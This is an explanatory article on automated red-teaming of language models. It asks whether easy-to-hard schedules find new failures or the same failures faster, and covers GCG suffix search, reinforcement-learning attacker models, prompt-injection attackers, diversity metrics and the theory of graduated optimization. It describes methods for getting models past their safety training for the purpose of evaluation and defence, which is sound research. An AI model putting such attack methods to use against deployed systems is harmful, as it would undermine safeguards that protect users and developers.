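# Do Easy-to-Hard Schedules Help Automated Red-Teaming Find Different Failures, or the Same Failures Faster?

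## How automated red-teaming searches for failures, and what an easy-to-hard schedule changes

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. For a language model, this means looking for prompts that make the model do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions, insulting a user or leaking private data. In automated red-teaming, a computer program (the attacker) does the searching. It proposes prompts, passes them to the model under test (the target model), scores the replies and uses the scores to propose better prompts. Some attackers work through easier versions of the problem before the real one, an order called a schedule or curriculum. Schedules can raise an attacker's success rate, but it is less clear whether they find failures that an attacker without a schedule would miss.

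### Why developers search automatically

Developers first relied on human testers, and they still use them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argued that hand-written test cases are too expensive, and therefore too few, to cover the ways a model can fail. Its experiment used one language model to generate half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to mark the offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%.

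OpenAI now gives much the same reason for building GPT-Red, an internal attacker that specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions, often hidden in an email or a web page, that divert a model from what its user or developer wants. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), human exercises take a long time to design and run, and don't produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training. In a set of scenarios where people had also attacked the model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

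Developers use the failures to measure risk, usually as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the target model fails. For example, OpenAI reports that about one in 2,000 direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, succeeds when GPT-Red attacks GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also train the model to refuse or ignore prompts that caused failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes sorting a set of the attacks by strength, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and keeping the stronger half for testing. The findings can also lead to changes outside the model. After an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on its browser agent, OpenAI shipped a retrained agent and stronger surrounding safeguards (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

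Both uses depend on what the search finds. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a run with no failures is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of prompt that the attacker produced. Training has a similar but weaker limit, because resistance partly carries over to attacks left out of training. Wallace and colleagues kept whole scenarios and classes of attack out of GPT-5.6's training, and the model still resisted more than half of those attacks. If a search misses a kind of failure, a developer can therefore measure a low failure rate on a model that is still open to attack.

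### Searching for a single prompt

Automated attackers come in two main types. One type optimizes a single prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the paper's experiments. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, typically a word or part of one.) GCG then alters the suffix to make a chosen reply more likely.

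Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y^*$ for the chosen reply. GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes the loss

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s)$$

Here $p(y^* \mid x, s)$ is the probability that the target model produces $y^*$ after reading the request and the suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y^*$, each given everything before it. For harmful requests, $y^*$ is only the opening of a reply, a phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening because many different full answers would count as a failure, so fixing one would be too narrow, and because a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

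Each step of the search has three parts:

1. For every position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token in that position. This gives a rough estimate, for the whole vocabulary at once, of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. Keep the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from this shortlist and run the target model on each of them to get the true loss.
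3. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and start again from the new suffix.

The true losses are necessary because the gradient only predicts the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is a larger one. Computing the gradient also requires access to the target model's weights, so attackers without that access must use other searches or reuse prompts found on open models.

Such a search covers a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. Llama 2, one of the models that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>90</sup> different suffixes of 20 tokens. About 640,000 suffixes differ from any given one by a single token. At each step, GCG shortlists 5,120 of these and tests 512, so a full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes.

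Because the sample is so small, the rule for choosing candidates matters a great deal. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is almost the same as GCG, except that at each step it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and asked them to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%. Llama 2 is now old, but a survey of jailbreak research by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reports that optimization-based attacks still bypass models with much stronger safety training.

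### Why the starting point matters

A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, which is a prompt that no single swap improves, although better prompts may exist. The local optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting prompts that lead the search to it.

For example, suppose a suffix has two tokens, each either A or B, and the losses are 3 for AA, 4 for AB, 5 for BA and 1 for BB. The best suffix is BB. A search that starts at AA and accepts only improvements never reaches BB, because AA's neighbours, AB and BA, are both worse than AA. A search that starts at AB or BA goes straight to BB. So AA is a local optimum whose basin contains only itself, and the other three strings make up the basin of BB.

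GCG is a little less rigid than this. Its published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix, so a run can escape a shallow local minimum. The candidates are also random, so two runs from one starting point may end in different places, and the edges of a basin are probabilistic. The search still depends on its starting point. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the search on one request from several starting suffixes, each built from a different punctuation mark or symbol, and the loss fell at different speeds. It fell faster still when they started from a suffix that already worked on another request. Their plot, which covers a single request, shows a difference in speed but not whether the runs would have arrived at different kinds of failure.

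### Training an attacker model

The other type of attacker is itself a language model, which researchers train by reinforcement learning: it writes prompts, receives a reward when the target model fails, and becomes more likely to write prompts like the ones that earned the reward. The product is a model that can write new prompts for new requests, where GCG delivers one finished suffix. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective as

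$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid z)\big)\right]$$

The attacker $\pi$ receives an instruction $z$ and writes a prompt $x$. The target model replies with $y$, and $R(y)$ scores how bad the reply is. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has drifted from that of a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, normally an ordinary pretrained language model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language, since training on reward alone might produce gibberish.

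Perez and colleagues also wanted this kind of penalty to stop the attacker from settling on one prompt that works, but it helped only in part. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its prompts contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This narrowing is called mode collapse. Hong and colleagues trace it to the objective, which rewards prompts that work but gives no extra reward for a new kind of prompt. Raising $\beta$ brings back some variety, but it also keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be poor at attacking.

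Trained attackers depend on their starting point too, but here the starting point is the initial model and the prompts it tends to write. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out what happens when that model almost never succeeds. Their training method samples a group of $K$ prompts for each task and compares their rewards. If all the prompts fail, the rewards are equal and there is no success to reinforce. The same holds if all of them succeed. When each prompt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

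$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K$$

If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about 1% of groups of ten contain a success and are therefore useful for training. If one in 100,000 succeeds, only about one group in 10,000 is useful, and training makes little progress. Yin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem and use an easy-to-hard schedule to address it.

### What a schedule can order

An easy-to-hard schedule replaces one hard problem with a series of problems, and each stage starts from the suffix or attacker weights that the previous stage produced. In the toy case, suppose a weaker target model gives AB a loss of 2 and leaves the other losses unchanged. A search that starts at AA now moves to AB and then to BB, so it is already at the best suffix when the real target model returns. But a badly chosen easy version can make the search fail. If it gave AA a loss of 0 instead, a search from AB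 would move to AA and remain stuck there when the real losses returned, whereas the same search on the real problem would have found BB.

Schedules differ in what they arrange from easy to hard. Four things can play this role.

An easy-to-hard schedule can change the smoothness of the objective, starting the search on a simplified function without the small dips that trap it. *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) gives the general form, a family of functions $H(x,t)$ that moves from an easy function at $t=0$ to the real objective at $t=1$. A common way to build the family is to blur the objective with a Gaussian and gradually reduce the blur. This approach is also called graduated non-convexity, as *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) notes, and it is the form of schedule that has mathematical guarantees. Tokens do not vary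 continuously, so a search over prompts needs a substitute for the blur. *A Continuation Method for Discrete Optimization* (2018) uses a graph, where the search climbs between neighbouring nodes on a series of smoothed functions and starts each stage at the solution of the one before. Prompts linked by one-token edits form a graph of this kind.

Some requests are easier to attack than others. On the Llama 2 chat model, Jia and colleagues easily found suffixes for requests about fraud but struggled with requests about pornography, so they used a suffix from a fraud request as the starting point for the others. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They optimized on one request, added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, and got better results than by optimizing on all of them from the start. They did not sort the requests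 by difficulty, but the problem grew harder as the suffix had to work on more of them.

An easy-to-hard schedule can vary **the strength of the target model** while keeping the requests fixed. Yin and colleagues trained one attacker against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, and finally GPT-5.6-Terra, the most robust of the three.

**A target model that keeps training.** In self-play, the developer trains the attacker and the target model together, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the target model for avoiding them. Attacks get harder without a preset schedule because the target model stops failing on simple attacks, so only more complex ones earn a reward. Wallace and colleagues, who trained GPT-Red this way, describe the result as "a useful curriculum for both models". Crude attempts to override instructions appeared early in training, while elaborate attacks that imitate the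 target model's reasoning appeared only later. Self-play differs from using a list of ever stronger models because the attacker's successes affect which weaknesses the target model loses next, which matters for counting failures.

All four are easy to confuse with an attack that escalates over a conversation, in which the attacker opens with harmless messages and works up to the harmful request. GPT-Red's training includes such attacks. The harmless messages are part of the attack and are still in the target model's context when it fails. In a schedule, the easy stages take place before the attack is written, so they don't appear in the final test prompt. Mia and colleagues' survey makes a similar distinction by classifying an attack's interaction structure separately from its optimization mechanism. Schedules and escalating attacks can occur together, since an attacker trained on a schedule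 may write multi-turn conversations.

### Faster or different

There are two hypotheses about what a schedule does compared with direct search, which is the same search run on the final problem from the start.

- **Faster:** direct search would reach the same failures, but it would need more compute.
- **Different:** direct search would not reach them at any realistic budget.

The word "realistic" is necessary because a random search that keeps restarting will reach almost anything given unlimited time. In the toy case, a direct search from a random starting point finds BB three times out of four, so a schedule reduces the number of runs very little. Real basins may be far smaller. If a fraction $q$ of starting points leads to a certain failure, direct search needs about $1/q$ runs to find it. If $q$ is one in a thousand, a schedule that finds the failure in one run replaces about a thousand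 direct runs, but a patient developer could still find it without the schedule. If $q$ is one in a trillion, only the schedule finds the failure in practice. The difference between the two hypotheses is therefore one of degree, and the same schedule may find some failures faster and also find others that direct search would miss in practice.

A fair test has to count all the compute, including what the schedule uses on its easy stages. It also needs a rule for when two failures count as the same. Two suffixes can share no tokens and still exploit the same weakness, so measuring how varied the wording is isn't enough to tell whether the failures are different.

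The answer affects how much a developer can trust a red-teaming test. If schedules only find the same failures faster, a large direct search gives a sound estimate of risk, and the schedule saves money. If they find different failures, a model can pass a large direct search and still have weaknesses that a scheduled attacker would find. Training on the results of direct search may then leave those weaknesses in place.

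Results from Yin and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether a schedule finds different failures or the same failures faster. An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra never succeeded, while one trained first against two weaker models succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the scheduled attacker had three rounds of training and the direct one had only one. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare successes. Before the final stage, an attacker trained only against GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, but Yin and colleagues note that this does not prove its chance of success was zero. If the attempts were independent, 1,800 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 600. At that rate, a few thousand more samples would probably have produced some successes to learn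 from, and the intermediate stage would have saved time. If the true rate was many orders of magnitude lower, no practical amount of sampling would have been enough.

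## How to tell a new kind of failure from an old one found sooner

Before comparing a schedule with direct search, an experimenter has to decide how long to run direct search before counting a failure as missed, and when two failures count as the same. The same data can support either hypothesis, depending on these choices.

### A difference of degree

A failure family is a group of failures that share a strategy, a type of harm or an internal cause. If runs are independent and each finds a member of the family with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

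$$Q(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that direct search finds a family of failures with probability 0.001 per run and that a schedule raises this to 0.05. With 100 runs each, direct search finds the family 9.5% of the time and the scheduled search 99.4% of the time. Most experiments of this size would show the scheduled search succeeding and direct search failing, which looks as if the schedule found a new kind of failure. But direct search would also find the family with 95% probability if given about 3,000 runs, compared with 59 for the scheduled search.

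| Probability per run | Found within 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | about 3 million |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

A family of failures is entirely new, rather than found sooner, only if direct runs have zero probability of finding it. No number of misses can prove that, including the 1,800 failed attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. If 3,000 direct runs all miss the family, the probability of finding it is probably below 0.001 per run.

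An experiment can establish a minimum speed-up. If a scheduled search finds a family of failures in 5% of runs and a direct search misses it in all 3,000 of its runs, the scheduled search is probably at least 50 times as fast.

### What a pure speed-up buys

A schedule is a pure speed-up if it multiplies the chance of finding each family of failures by the same factor. With a factor of 50, one scheduled run is about as likely to find a given family as 50 direct runs, as long as the chances stay small, and both searches tend to find the families in the same order. If the factor varies widely between families, the schedule finds different failures. For example, it might raise the chance of finding a rare family from 0.001 to 0.05 and lower the chance for a common one from 0.2 to 0.01, so that the scheduled search usually finds the rare family first.

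Even a pure speed-up will find some failures that direct search misses on the same budget. How many depends on how much the families of failure vary in their chance of being found. Researchers have studied this in more detail for software than for language models. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate what more machines would have found, they divided the recorded time of every discovery by the increase in machines, so doubling the machines halved each time. This assumes that the machines lose no time in coordinating.

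Adding machines finds the same bugs sooner. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This speed-up follows from the design, which divides every time by 512. The empirical finding is that each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, so a steady supply of new ones takes exponentially more machines. When Böhme and Falk plotted the additional vulnerabilities against the number of doublings, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. Some programs showed even smaller gains. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than 8 machines did, by one measure.

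The formula for $Q(n)$ explains the pattern. If family $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of families that $n$ runs find is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Each term stays near zero until $n$ approaches $1/p_i$ and then climbs to one. If the probabilities span many orders of magnitude, each doubling of $n$ lets the search find another batch of bugs. In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, 1,000 bugs were spread evenly over 32 doublings, from bugs that a single machine almost always finds to bugs that need about four billion machines. Each doubling then adds about 31 bugs. The pattern would disappear if all bugs were equally likely, because the search would find most of them at about the same time.

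In that simulation, a pure fiftyfold speed-up equals 5.6 doublings and finds about 175 additional bugs on the same budget. Direct search would find just as many if it ran 50 times as long. So a list of failures that only the scheduled attacker found does not by itself show that the schedule finds different failures. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs, because a small gain in coverage over a fixed time can reflect a very large difference in the computation needed.

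The formulas also apply to any prompt search that makes independent runs with fixed chances, such as GCG restarted from random suffixes. It is less certain that the chances of failure families in language models are spread as widely as those of software bugs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes a similar law, in which the number of named failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Its support comes from the final counts in existing lists of errors. The direct test, counting the types that appear as the sample grows, has yet to be done.

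The analogy is weaker for trained attackers, whose chances of finding each family of failures change as they learn. Mode collapse can push some of those chances towards zero, so running the same attacker for longer may add nothing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out another difference in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*: software testers usually aim for even coverage of a program's inputs and outputs, while testers of AI systems want to cover what users will do after release.

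How hard a bug is to find also depends on the tool. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose comments Böhme and Falk collected, objected that better ways of altering inputs can cut the effort needed to find individual bugs by orders of magnitude. A fuzzer given the grammar of its inputs, for instance, covers more code with a fraction of the computing power. Sharing partial progress can also help. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that each kept their own collection of promising inputs did little better than 32 that kept none, whereas fuzzers that shared their collections covered far more code. A schedule passes partial progress from one stage to the next, so it could change the chances of finding some families much more than others. The scaling law can't rule this out because it describes a search whose method stays the same.

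### Levels at which two failures can differ

In a hypothetical example, a shop's chatbot must not reveal customers' addresses or insult anyone. Direct search finds prompt A, which obtains an address by asking for it inside a short story. A scheduled search finds three other prompts. Prompts B and C also obtain an address, B through a film script and C by asking for a translation of a customer's file. Prompt D obtains an insult through a short story. How many new failures did the schedule find?

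| Level | B: address, film script | C: address, translation | D: insult, short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | new | new | new |
| Local optimum | probably new | probably new | probably new |
| Strategy | old | new | old |
| Harm category | old | old | new |
| Internal mechanism | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Counting by wording gives three. Counting by local optima gives almost the same answer, because two finished searches that end at different prompts have nearly always reached different optima. But if the search that produced B stopped early, and a few more edits would have turned B into A, both belong to the same basin of attraction and count as one. The number of optima also depends on the search method, since a method that can replace whole sentences has fewer places to get stuck than one that swaps single tokens.

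Counting by strategy gives one new failure, prompt C, which uses a new strategy for an old harm. Counting by harm category also gives one, prompt D, which uses an old strategy for a new harm. Counting new combinations of strategy and harm gives two, and requiring both to be new gives none.

The internal mechanism is whatever in the model's processing causes the failure. If the chatbot overlooks a request for private data whenever the request sits inside another task, then A, B and C have one cause, and a single repair could stop all three. But A and B may look alike and work for different reasons. Reading the prompts isn't enough to tell which is true, so someone has to experiment on the model.

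One practical substitute is to ask whether a repair for one failure also stops the other. Li and colleagues list this as one of three possible rules for deciding whether a failure is new. Under the repair rule, a failure is new if the existing repairs would not stop it. Under a fixed list of failure types, it is new if its type has not come up before. Under a similarity rule, it is new if it is far enough from all earlier failures, for example in an embedding space, where a model represents texts as points. They accept any rule under which an exact repeat never counts as new and a longer record of past failures never turns an old failure into a new one.

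The right level depends on what the developer will do with the results. The repair rule is the most relevant for training, because training on a failure that earlier training already prevents adds little. A developer who has to report which harms a model can cause needs the harm category. New wording alone doesn't matter for either purpose unless the defence is a filter that blocks particular strings.

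### Common measures and how they mislead

**Self-BLEU** measures variety of wording. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that checks how many of a text's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt $x_i$ against all the others and averages over the $N$ prompts:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i;\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

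A low value means that the prompts share little wording. BLEU multiplies the four results, so in its basic form it is zero for any prompt that shares no four-word sequence with the others. Once most prompts score zero, the measure has saturated, and an attacker with one strategy and a large vocabulary gets the same excellent score as an attacker with ten strategies. GCG's strings of unrelated tokens score well from the start. The value also tends to rise with the number of prompts, because a larger set offers more chances of a match, so comparisons need sets of equal size.

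Comparing wording is more useful for removing near-copies. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, count a successful prompt only if its overlap in two-word sequences with every earlier success is below one third, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. The remaining prompts may still cluster on one topic, so they also estimate the number of topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts.

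**Embedding distance** is meant to measure how much prompts differ in meaning. A separate model turns each prompt into a vector, and the distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Researchers usually report the average over all pairs, which doesn't show how many families a set contains. If prompts within a family are identical, a large set split evenly between two families at a distance of 1 has an average distance of 0.5. A large set split evenly among ten families at a distance of 0.5 from one another has an average of only 0.45.

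A search can also be narrow despite high embedding distance. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that two kinds of trained attacker scored fairly well on embedding distance while concentrating on a single category of harm. The sample prompts from one of them were all requests for ways to locate a person.

Prompt length distorts the measure in the other direction. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares a trained attacker's spread with its spread before training:

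$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between the prompts the attacker writes for request $b$ after $u$ updates. An ADR of 0.75 means a quarter of the original spread is gone. But longer prompts lie closer together even before training. The untrained attacker's average distance was about 0.25 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 among the longest third. In two of the three runs, the prompts roughly doubled in length during training, so part of the fall in ADR may come from length alone. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final ADR values were 0.07 to 0.09 higher. ADR also leaves out differences between requests, so it can't show whether an attacker has reached a new category of harm.

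Yun and colleagues instead propose measuring **distance between harm categories**. A classifier assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories of harm or to a twelfth, harmless category. Two prompts have distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. This measure detects the narrow attackers that embedding distance misses, but it ignores strategy, so an attacker that used a single trick on every category would score almost the maximum.

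The score also counts "harmless" as a category, so a set with half privacy prompts and half harmless ones scores 0.5, the same as an even split between two real harms. The result depends on the classifier's judgement too. One of Yun and colleagues' examples of varied attacks is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialized advice.

**Strategy labels** sort prompts by the trick they use. Tava wrote descriptions of seven strategies, such as fictional framing and claims of authority, and a program gave each successful attack the label with the nearest description in embedding space. The program was meant to label an attack "Other" if it was not close enough to any description, but it did so for none of the more than 6,000 successes in the reported samples. The attacker may have used only those seven strategies, or the program may have forced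 unfamiliar ones into the nearest group. Nobody checked the labels by hand. The program also gives only one label to an attack that combines several tricks.

An attacker can become more varied when measured by strategy labels but less varied when measured by the distance between prompts. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a run in which successive updates made the mix of strategies more even, while the average distance between prompts with the same strategy and request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

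When a program groups failures into clusters itself, instead of using a supplied list of groups, it can find more clusters simply because there are more failures. When the failure-finding system *ProbeLLM* was run on several models, models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. *ProbeLLM* (2026) interprets this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the larger number of failures could also explain it. A scheduled attacker with a higher success rate might gain clusters in the same way, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of failures from each method.

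**Cross-attack success rate** uses an experiment instead of a similarity score. Researchers train a copy of the target model to refuse the prompts from method X, then attack it with the prompts from method Y. If many of Y's prompts still work, training on X's prompts did not protect the model against them. Running the test in both directions shows whether one method's failures cover the other's. Of the five measures, this one is closest to the repair rule and to the question a developer faces.

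The result depends on how well the training generalizes. If the training is too light, the copy may learn to recognize only X's wording, and Y can then succeed with the same strategy in other words. Heavy training may make the copy refuse almost everything, so that even a truly different attack fails. Checking that the copy still answers harmless requests guards against this error. Y may also succeed because its prompts are stronger versions of X's. A 30% success rate after the training is stronger evidence of a new kind of failure if Y succeeded 40% of the time before the training than if it always succeeded.

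### Tests for the evidence

Four tests follow from these problems. A study that fails one may still show that a schedule is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the schedule finds different failures.

The first is a matched budget, which includes the easy stages. If a scheduled run uses four times the budget of a direct run, 59 scheduled runs should be compared with 236 direct runs. In the earlier example, 236 direct runs would find the rare family 21% of the time, compared with 6% for 59. The number of attempts at test time must match as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between different quantities, such as success on a single try and success on the best of many. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Both methods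 also need the same accurate judge of what counts as a failure.

Success curves should run until they flatten. In Tava's second study, after 12 updates, the attacker's ADR was 0.50 against a fixed target model and 0.89 against a target that kept training. After 24 updates, the values were 0.52 and 0.55, so a study that stopped at 12 would have reported a large difference that later almost vanished. For counts of failure families, the budget axis should be logarithmic. In Böhme and Falk's simulation, a search that has made 1,000 runs finds only about four more bugs in the next 100. The curve looks flat on a linear axis, although continuing to 2,000 runs would find 31 more.

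The Good–Turing estimator estimates the chance that a search's next run will reveal a new family by dividing the number of families seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 20 families have appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 2%. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if the tester checks it after every run and stops when it is low enough. The estimate applies only to the search that produced the runs. If direct search has almost nothing left to find while a scheduled search keeps producing new families, that is good evidence that the two searches find different failures. For trained attackers, the direct search needs fresh training runs, because one attacker may stop finding new families due to mode collapse.

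Several seeds are necessary because chance strongly affects these searches. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so repeating the run with other seeds shows how much the outcome varies. In one of Yun and colleagues' cross-attack tests, the target model blocked 69% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points over three seeds. Two of Tava's attackers had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their ADR already differed clearly by the second. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small evaluations also give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Rare failures need especially large samples.

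Finally, researchers should fix the rule for counting families before they see the results, including the level of difference, the cutoff and the number of prompts to compare. Tava's first study shows how much such choices can affect the conclusion. Before training, Tava decided that an attacker had lost diversity only if its ADR and the whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75, among other conditions. One run did not meet this criterion at the second check because its interval ended at 0.754. All three runs met it at the last check, but none would have with the length-matched version of ADR, which Tava added later.

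## What the mathematics of graduated optimization proves

Graduated optimization starts the search on a smoothed version of the objective. Its theory covers functions of real numbers, not prompts, but for simple functions we can calculate exactly where a scheduled search and a direct search end, without uncertainty from budgets, judges or random seeds.

### Graduated non-convexity

Blake and Zisserman (1987) set out the original method in *Visual Reconstruction*, a book about recovering clean signals and images from noisy data. One problem in the book is fitting a curve to a row of $N$ noisy measurements. The curve should be smooth except at the few places where the signal really jumps, so they model it as an elastic string whose links break when stretched too far. Each link may be whole or broken, so there can be up to $2^N$ local minima.

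A convex function has no such traps. It is bowl-shaped, so a search that only goes downhill reaches the lowest value from any starting point. Graduated non-convexity (GNC) uses this as follows:

1. Build a convex function that approximates the true cost.
2. Minimize it from any starting point.
3. Change the function slightly towards the true cost and minimize again, starting from the previous solution.
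4. Repeat until the function is the true cost, or very close to it.

In the book's example the amount of simplification falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/32.

The convex function also provides a check on the answer. Blake and Zisserman built it so that it never exceeds the true cost. If the two are equal at the convex function's minimum, no other point can have a lower true cost, and the search has found the global minimum at the first stage.

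Blake and Zisserman proved that GNC gives the correct answer for a significant class of signals. They thought it unlikely that a strong general result could be found for arbitrary functions, and they found that other plausible convex approximations did not lead to the global minimum. Mohammad-Djafari, Carfantan and Nikolova, in *New Advances in Bayesian Calculation for Linear and Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, extended the method to tasks such as deblurring and tomography. They wrote that there is "no theoretical ground" for hoping that the sequence of solutions converges to the global minimum, although this hope seems realistic in many applications.

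### Smoothing a function by averaging

Blake and Zisserman designed their convex function by hand for one kind of problem. A more general recipe replaces the value at each point with an average over nearby points:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[f(x+\sigma u)\right]$$

Here $u$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood being averaged. A large $\sigma$ smooths away small dips, and $\sigma = 0$ gives back the original function. The gradient of $F_\sigma$ is the average gradient of $f$ over the same neighbourhood (*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy*, 2026), so a program can estimate it by sampling a few nearby points.

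Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes*, gave a reason for smoothing with Gaussian noise. The ideal simplification of a function is its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never lies above it. The envelope is usually too hard to compute, but a certain equation gradually deforms any function into it. Mobahi and Fisher proved that Gaussian smoothing is the best simple (affine) approximation to this equation. The result justifies the choice of Gaussian smoothing, but it doesn't guarantee that gradually removing the smoothing leads to the best solution, and the smoothed function may not even be convex.

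### Two wells

The following function has two wells, and the deeper one is narrow:

$$f(x) = -e^{-(x-3)^2/0.02} - 0.8\,e^{-(x+3)^2/2}$$

The well at $x=3$ has depth 1 and width 0.1, where width means the standard deviation of the Gaussian curve. The well at $x=-3$ has depth 0.8 and width 1. Smoothing multiplies the depth of a well of width $s$ by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

so it flattens the narrow well much faster. At $\sigma=1$ the narrow well has a depth of about 0.10 and the wide one about 0.57.

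The table compares direct descent with schedules that start at different values of $\sigma$ and reduce it in small steps. Starting points are uniformly distributed between −6 and 6, and each descent takes small steps until it converges.

| $\sigma$ at the start | Depth of the narrow well | Depth of the wide well | Starts that end in the narrow well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct search) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 30% |
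| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0% |

At $\sigma=3$ the smoothed function has a single minimum, near $x=-2.87$, and a search from any starting point goes there. The narrow well reappears as a separate dip only when $\sigma$ falls below about 1.7, and by then the search is already in the wide well. It stays there even after $\sigma$ drops below 0.08 and the narrow well becomes the deeper one again.

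This schedule leads the search to the worse optimum and reduces the number of optima found. Ten direct searches from random starts find both wells 97% of the time, whereas any number of searches that start at $\sigma=3$ find only one. If the wells swapped depths, the same schedule would find the best solution from every start, compared with about 70% of starts for direct search, but it would still miss the other well.

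The schedule that starts at $\sigma=1$ can find either well, because the two are still separate at that level. Its main advantage is speed. At $x=5$ the original function is almost flat, with a slope of about $10^{-13}$, and a real program would stop long before reaching the well at $x=3$. Smoothing raises the slope to about 0.03. On this function, a mild schedule finds the same optima faster, while a strong one finds fewer of them.

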